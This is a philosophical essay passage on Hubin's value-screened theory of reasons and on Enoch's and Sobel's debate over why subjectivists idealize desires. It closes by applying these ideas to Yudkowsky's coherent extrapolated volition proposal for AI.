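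Hubin's formula doesn't yet cover people whose values conflict with each other. Noggle discusses Connie Rosati's example of a man called Randy, who has built his life around Ayn Rand's philosophy of selfishness. Randy also craves friendship, but his principles make him rude and dogmatic, and people avoid him. If friendship is also one of his values, then a wish to put a friend first serves one value and conflicts with another. Taken literally, the formula screens values as well as desires, so it has the even stranger result that Randy's two values might disqualify each other and leave him with no reason to pursue either. Noggle suggests that Randy may have to give one of them up, and can decide by asking which fits better with the rest of what he cares about.

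### Cruel and mistaken values

The theory doesn't require a person's values to be decent. Hubin accepts this, and says he would urge people with Nazi values to act against what his theory counts as their reasons. He compares reasons to laws. A lawyer can say that a statute is valid within a legal system without approving of the system, and Hubin can say that an action is rationally advisable for someone, given that person's values, without recommending it. On this understanding, the theory doesn't endorse cruelty, but it does imply that a cruel person has no reason to stop unless stopping would serve something else he wants or values.

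The screen makes this worse in one respect. Suppose a camp guard with Nazi values feels sudden pity for a prisoner and wants to let him go. The standard theory implies that his pity gives him some reason to do so, but the value-screened theory implies that it gives him none, because it conflicts with his values as the mother's urge conflicts with hers. People who find the value-screened theory attractive usually have in mind someone whose values are better than her impulses, but sometimes, as with the guard, the impulses are better.

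Values can also rest on mistakes. If a preacher values chastity only because he thinks God commands it, his value is derivative, and Hubin can correct the belief behind it as he did with Gil and the body-building course. This requires the screen to use only intrinsic values, but Hubin includes the word "intrinsic" only when he states the value-based theory, not when he states the value-screened theory.

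A value that began with a mistake but no longer depends on it is a harder case. A woman whose parents taught her that pleasure offends God may stop believing this but still value austerity for its own sake and despise her wish to dance. On Hubin's theory, that wish gives her no reason to dance. Her case supports idealizing desires better than that of the man who dislikes dogs, because her value cancels her reasons to do many things she would enjoy, whereas his dislike gives him some mistaken reasons to avoid dogs.

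Hubin can offer the austere woman some help. In the 2001 paper, he describes Amelia, who longs for a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother and wastes so much effort on it that she achieves little else. Hubin says that she has reason to rid herself of this longing, if she can do so easily enough, because her other ends would then fare better. Reitsma (2017), in *Yes, the Theory Is Abstemious, but*, likewise argues that subjectivists can criticize a person's basic desires by appeal to her other concerns. The austere woman might therefore have reason to give up austerity for the sake of her friendships or her health, but until she does, it will still screen out her wish to dance.

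### Choosing one's values

Hubin also has to explain why values should have this power, much as the philosopher David Enoch asks idealizers why only some desires count. Hubin suggests that autonomous agency requires it, though he calls this a gesture towards an answer. Every desire gives a reason to a simple creature that has no values, but a reflective being has to be able to organize her deliberation so that some of her desires carry no weight.

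This explains why she might ignore a desire when she deliberates, but it doesn't yet show that the desire gives her no reason. A judge may have to disregard illegally obtained evidence, but the evidence still bears on whether the defendant committed the crime. Hubin needs the stronger conclusion because rational advisability concerns what a person has reason to do, not how she deliberates.

He also finds it attractive that people might partly choose their values. He doubts that he could simply will himself to have the values he wants, but he thinks that a person might choose which of the concerns that already guide her will work as values. Hubin similarly wrote in 1999 that people sometimes "try on" a way of valuing things, and that this can be an act of self-creation, not just a way of learning what they already want.

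Choosing values in this way would give people an odd power over their reasons. Suppose a man wants to help his unemployed brother but would rather not have a reason to. If he could make strict self-reliance one of his values, his desire to help would conflict with it and stop giving him a reason. Shemmer argues that, other things being equal, a person cannot rationally will reasons away. He concludes that any desire that gives a reason to act must also give a reason to keep that desire. By the same argument, the man's desire to help his brother should give him a reason not to adopt a value that would stop it from giving him reasons. Hubin's theory can allow for that reason, but only until the man has adopted the value.

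## What justifies idealizing, in theories of value and in a plan for AI

Even if some kind of full information gave the right verdict on the tripe, the partner and every other case, an idealizer would still have to explain why an informed person's desires should settle what is good for an uninformed one. Subjectivists say that things are good for people because people want them, yet the uninformed person does not have the desires that information would give her. Hubin mostly asks whether idealizing gets the cases wrong. David Enoch, who believes that reasons do not depend on what anyone wants, asks what entitles a subjectivist to idealize at all.

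### Why anyone improves a watch

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), Enoch compares idealizing desires to maintaining a watch. People charge the battery and clean the mechanism because the time does not depend on what the watch shows, so a neglected watch may be wrong. If the watch's reading determined the time, whatever it showed would be correct, and nobody would have that reason to maintain it. Enoch thinks subjectivists are in this situation. Improving desires with information would make sense if desires merely tracked what is good, but subjectivists think desires make things good, so it is unclear what there is to improve.

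Idealizers could answer that their theory gives better verdicts than one that counts every actual desire. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but he thinks many theories could fit the same verdicts, so the fit alone is no reason to prefer any one of them. A theory that starts from actual desires and adds corrections until its verdicts are right looks ad hoc to him.

They could also appeal, as the philosopher David Lewis did, to how people ordinarily make up their minds. Someone who is unsure about moving to the country might try to imagine a wet February there, and trust her preference more afterwards. Enoch explains this habit by saying that people think they are discovering something about value that was already true. If he is right about what they think, the habit doesn't support a theory on which their responses make things valuable, even if they are mistaken.

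Enoch makes one exception, for idealizers who think that ordinary thought about value is confused and who offer a replacement that keeps as much of it as they can defend. They can keep the habit of imagining options vividly and drop the belief in independent values that came with it. Enoch concedes that these revisionary idealizers are better placed to justify idealizing, and he officially concludes only that no other kind of idealizer is likely to have a good rationale. The exception is large. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, counts Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Bernard Williams among those who offered their theories as revisions of this kind. Still, revisionists have to decide which parts of ordinary practice to keep, so even they could use a positive reason to idealize.

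### Sobel's perfect forecast

Sobel offers such a reason, and he thinks idealizers had it in mind all along. His model is a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry for each, and vary the order so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. They can do this without any idea which flavour will win, and a double-blind design would stop them from steering the result. They do assume there is a fact about what each flavour tastes like to her, but this is an ordinary fact about experience and leaves open which flavour she will prefer.

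Sobel thinks full information serves the same purpose in larger choices. He quotes the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who suggested identifying what is good with what a person would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. So even if no values exist apart from desires, a subjectivist still has to get right what each option would be like, a matter of fact about which people are often mistaken.

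Sobel also has to explain why a desire formed without the forecast should count for less. In one of his examples, a woman desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, although they are incompatible and the marriage would fail. Sobel doesn't deny that she wants to marry him, but she is attracted to the marriage as she pictures it, and she can't have that marriage. If a person's good depends on what she wants, a theory needs a way to tell whether a given thing really is what she wants. Sobel's test is whether she would want it if she accurately understood what it is like. He therefore regards idealizing as a continuation of the subjectivist's own thought.

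He also doubts that idealizers chose their conditions to reach answers they already believed in. Critics often complain that nobody can know much about what a fully informed person would want, so full information would be a strange condition to choose for securing a particular answer.

Sobel accepts that the rationale loses its force where no perfect forecast is possible. He had argued in 1994 that nobody could accurately forecast every first kiss she might have, because after a few of them she could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone. In 2009 he still thought informed-desire accounts were the most plausible theories of well-being available, but he did not try to remove this difficulty.

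Applied to Hubin's tripe case, the ice cream test counts against Brandt more than one might expect, because the testers exclude influences that would interfere with the tasting. They would hardly show the taster a film about dairy farming just before she tried the vanilla, even if the film were accurate. By the same standard, the tripe lover already has the information she needs, since she knows how the dinner will taste. A vivid lesson about stomachs would interfere with her response to the tripe, as toothpaste would with the taster's response to the ice cream. This gives an idealizer a principled way to limit the information, and Brandt had no such way.

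But Sobel asks for an accurate understanding of the option, "phenomenological and otherwise", and there is good reason to include more than how it would feel. A marriage to someone who secretly despises you might feel exactly like a happy one, and most people would not want it. If an accurate understanding includes hidden facts about a spouse, it is hard to see why it wouldn't include hidden facts about a dinner. Sobel gives a good reason for people to know what they are choosing, but he doesn't say which true and upsetting facts are part of what they choose.

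### What Enoch and Sobel make of Hubin

Enoch thinks that the ideas behind subjectivism support a default of actual desires, so only a departure from them needs a defence. Railton, for example, wanted a person's good to engage her, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as she is, not her advisor. The default matters to Enoch's argument because he allows that if subjectivism were neutral between actual and informed desires, the better verdicts of idealizing theories would be reason enough to adopt them.

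Sobel replies that informed desires can connect a person to her good just as well. Butter pecan ice cream suits someone who would like it if he tried it, even if he doesn't want any now, and parents rely on this when they say "try it, you might like it". Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and it would be odd to refuse to ask because the desires formed on their advice might be alien. Sobel adds that counting every actual desire is a poor way to avoid alienation, because people are alienated from some of their actual desires, as Hubin's unwilling addict is.

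Hubin doesn't idealize basic desires, but he doesn't count every actual desire either. In a footnote, Enoch asks why only intrinsic desires, and whatever really serves them, should count. He calls this challenge "exactly analogous" to the one idealizers face, though he allows that Hubin may be able to meet it. Hubin can meet it fairly easily for derivative desires. A theory that counts Gil's desire for Gwendolyn's attention can ignore his desire for the body-building course without leaving out anything he cares about. The value screen is harder to defend because it sets aside some intrinsic desires.

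Sobel is more generous, saying that Hubin's approach makes the appeal to actual desires "much more palatable" and may fit the cases as well as idealizing does. In the case of the doomed marriage, Hubin would take the woman's disappointment after the wedding as a sign that she never had a basic desire for that marriage, whereas Sobel would say that whether the marriage is good for her depends on what she would want if she understood what it would be like.

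In *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, a reply to Sobel, Enoch holds that the challenge stands. He observes that philosophers who think our responses determine what is good usually give that role to only some of our actual responses. A critic can also object that the case of the sweetheart in Sobel's argument does more to explain why a misinformed desire should lose its authority than why a desire that a person has never had should gain any.

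### The pineapple and the beetle

Sobel's example of such a desire involves pineapple. He supposes that he would love the taste but has no desire to try it, and it still seems that eating some would benefit him. An informed-desire account explains this by what he would want if he knew the taste. Hubin can explain it too, as he does the skydiver case, because someone with no desire for pineapple presumably still wants to enjoy his food. Sobel reports a similar explanation from a referee, who suggested that information in the ice cream test may only help people get an enjoyment they already wanted.

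The two theories disagree only when the new thing would serve none of a person's present desires. Such a case is hard to construct with pleasure, since nearly everyone wants it. A better example is a woman who has no interest in a rare beetle on a distant island, but who would want the species to survive for its own sake if she knew all about it. She has no general concern for wildlife, she will never think about the beetle again, and its survival would serve nothing she wants. A theory that bases reasons on informed desires implies that she has some reason to send money to protect the beetle. Hubin's theory implies that she has none, and that the desire she would gain from the information is a counterfeit. Sobel writes mainly about well-being, but he believes his claims extend to reasons.

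Sobel could say that her indifference is hardly a response to the beetle, since she barely knows what it is. That seems right, but it only means that her indifference counts for little, not that she has a reason to help. He could add that she is already the sort of person whom the beetle would move, much as butter pecan already suits the man who would like it. But full information covers every beetle, dying language and village church in the world, and a great many of them might move her. If each one that would move her gives her a reason now, she has an enormous number of reasons unconnected with anything she cares about, so Hubin's verdict seems better here.

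It does have a drawback, which Joe Carlsmith's essay *On the limits of idealized values* helps to show. Like Hubin, Carlsmith is drawn to the thought that people can learn from the world how to achieve their ends, but not which ends to pursue. He also wants to explain how people can question what they should value and get the answer wrong. Idealizing allows for both, because a person's present values may differ from those of her idealized self. Hubin leaves much less room for mistakes about ends. On his theory, the woman can be wrong about what she wants or how to get it. But if she cares about very little, she has few reasons, and she makes no mistake by failing to care about more.

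### Later answers to Enoch

Later writers disagree about whether subjectivists need to idealize. Dale Dorsey (2017) argues that the heart of subjectivism does require it, though not in the way most subjectivists think. In *Why Subjectivists about Welfare Needn't Idealize*, Eden Lin (2019) proposes that something is good for a person in a given course of events if she favours it in that same course of events. Pineapple would then be good for Sobel because he would like it when he ate it, whatever a better-informed Sobel would want. Lemaire also counts only actual attitudes in *A Stringent but Critical Actualist Subjectivism about Well-Being* (2016). In *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020), he discusses people who have adapted their wants to oppression. Such wants provide some of the best cases for idealizing, but Lemaire thinks it is a mistake to erase or replace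 them by appeal to what these people would want under ideal conditions.

Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, objects that Sobel's rationale covers at best one part of a theory of a person's good and has no prospect of extending to moral or aesthetic value. His own rationale, which he takes from Hume and Adam Smith, starts with the problems that uncorrected attitudes cause. People who act on just any desire may end up with ill health, garish wallpaper or a broken marriage, which they themselves want to avoid. So they learn to discount some of their responses and defer to people better placed to judge. For Kauppinen, a point of view is ideal when adopting it most reliably avoids such problems. For self-interest, this means gathering information, considering one's future desires and making one's attitudes more coherent.

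This rationale doesn't assume independent values, and it starts from what people already want, so Hubin has little reason to reject it as practical advice. But Kauppinen also wants the ideal point of view to determine what is desirable, and it isn't obvious that its usefulness gives it that authority. Deferring to informed desires could save most people a lot of trouble and still be bad advice for the tripe lover. She can say that a generally good method has failed in her case only if the method doesn't also determine what is desirable for her.

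### Coherent extrapolated volition

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would idealize desires on a very large scale. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed that a powerful AI should act on what people would jointly want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were "more the people we wished we were".

One of Yudkowsky's examples is much more modest. Someone wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes, and he wrongly guesses that it is in box A. Yudkowsky says there is a sense in which this person wants box B. Hubin's 2003 paper doesn't discuss AI, but his theory gives the same result here. The desire for box A is derivative and rests on a false belief, as Gil's desire for the course did, so nobody has to idealize a basic desire.

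Making people "more the people we wished we were" goes further. A shy man might wish he were outgoing. An outgoing version of him would want a big birthday party, but he would hate one. On Hubin's theory, his wish may give him a reason to become more outgoing, but it doesn't give him a reason to hold the party while he is still shy. Hubin's value screen also relies on a person's own ideals, but it only sets desires aside, whereas CEV could add new ones.

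Yudkowsky also says that the AI should extrapolate people's volition in the way they wish it to. People's actual desires could then justify idealizing. If people want an AI to follow their informed wishes, Hubin can agree that this gives them some reason to let it. But many people have no wishes about extrapolation, and others may not foresee how it would affect them. The AI could instead follow the wishes about extrapolation that they would have if they knew more, but it would then already be idealizing, and their actual wishes would no longer justify it.

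But Enoch's challenge is to theories of what makes things good, and CEV need not be such a theory. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson describe it as an epistemic proposal rather than a metaphysical one. If CEV is a way of finding out what to do, an AI's designers can improve it for the same reason people charge a watch, which is to make it more reliable.

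Designers could even accept Hubin's theory about what the AI should be trying to find out. The AI would then treat people's informed wishes as evidence of what they already want and value, and a counterfeit would be a measurement error. Designers could look for such errors by checking whether new information had corrected a belief or merely upset someone. This check is easiest when people would readily agree with the result once it was explained, as the man would on learning where the diamond was. But Yudkowsky also allows for results that people today would find incomprehensible, and then they could not check for themselves whether the AI had understood their wishes or distorted them.
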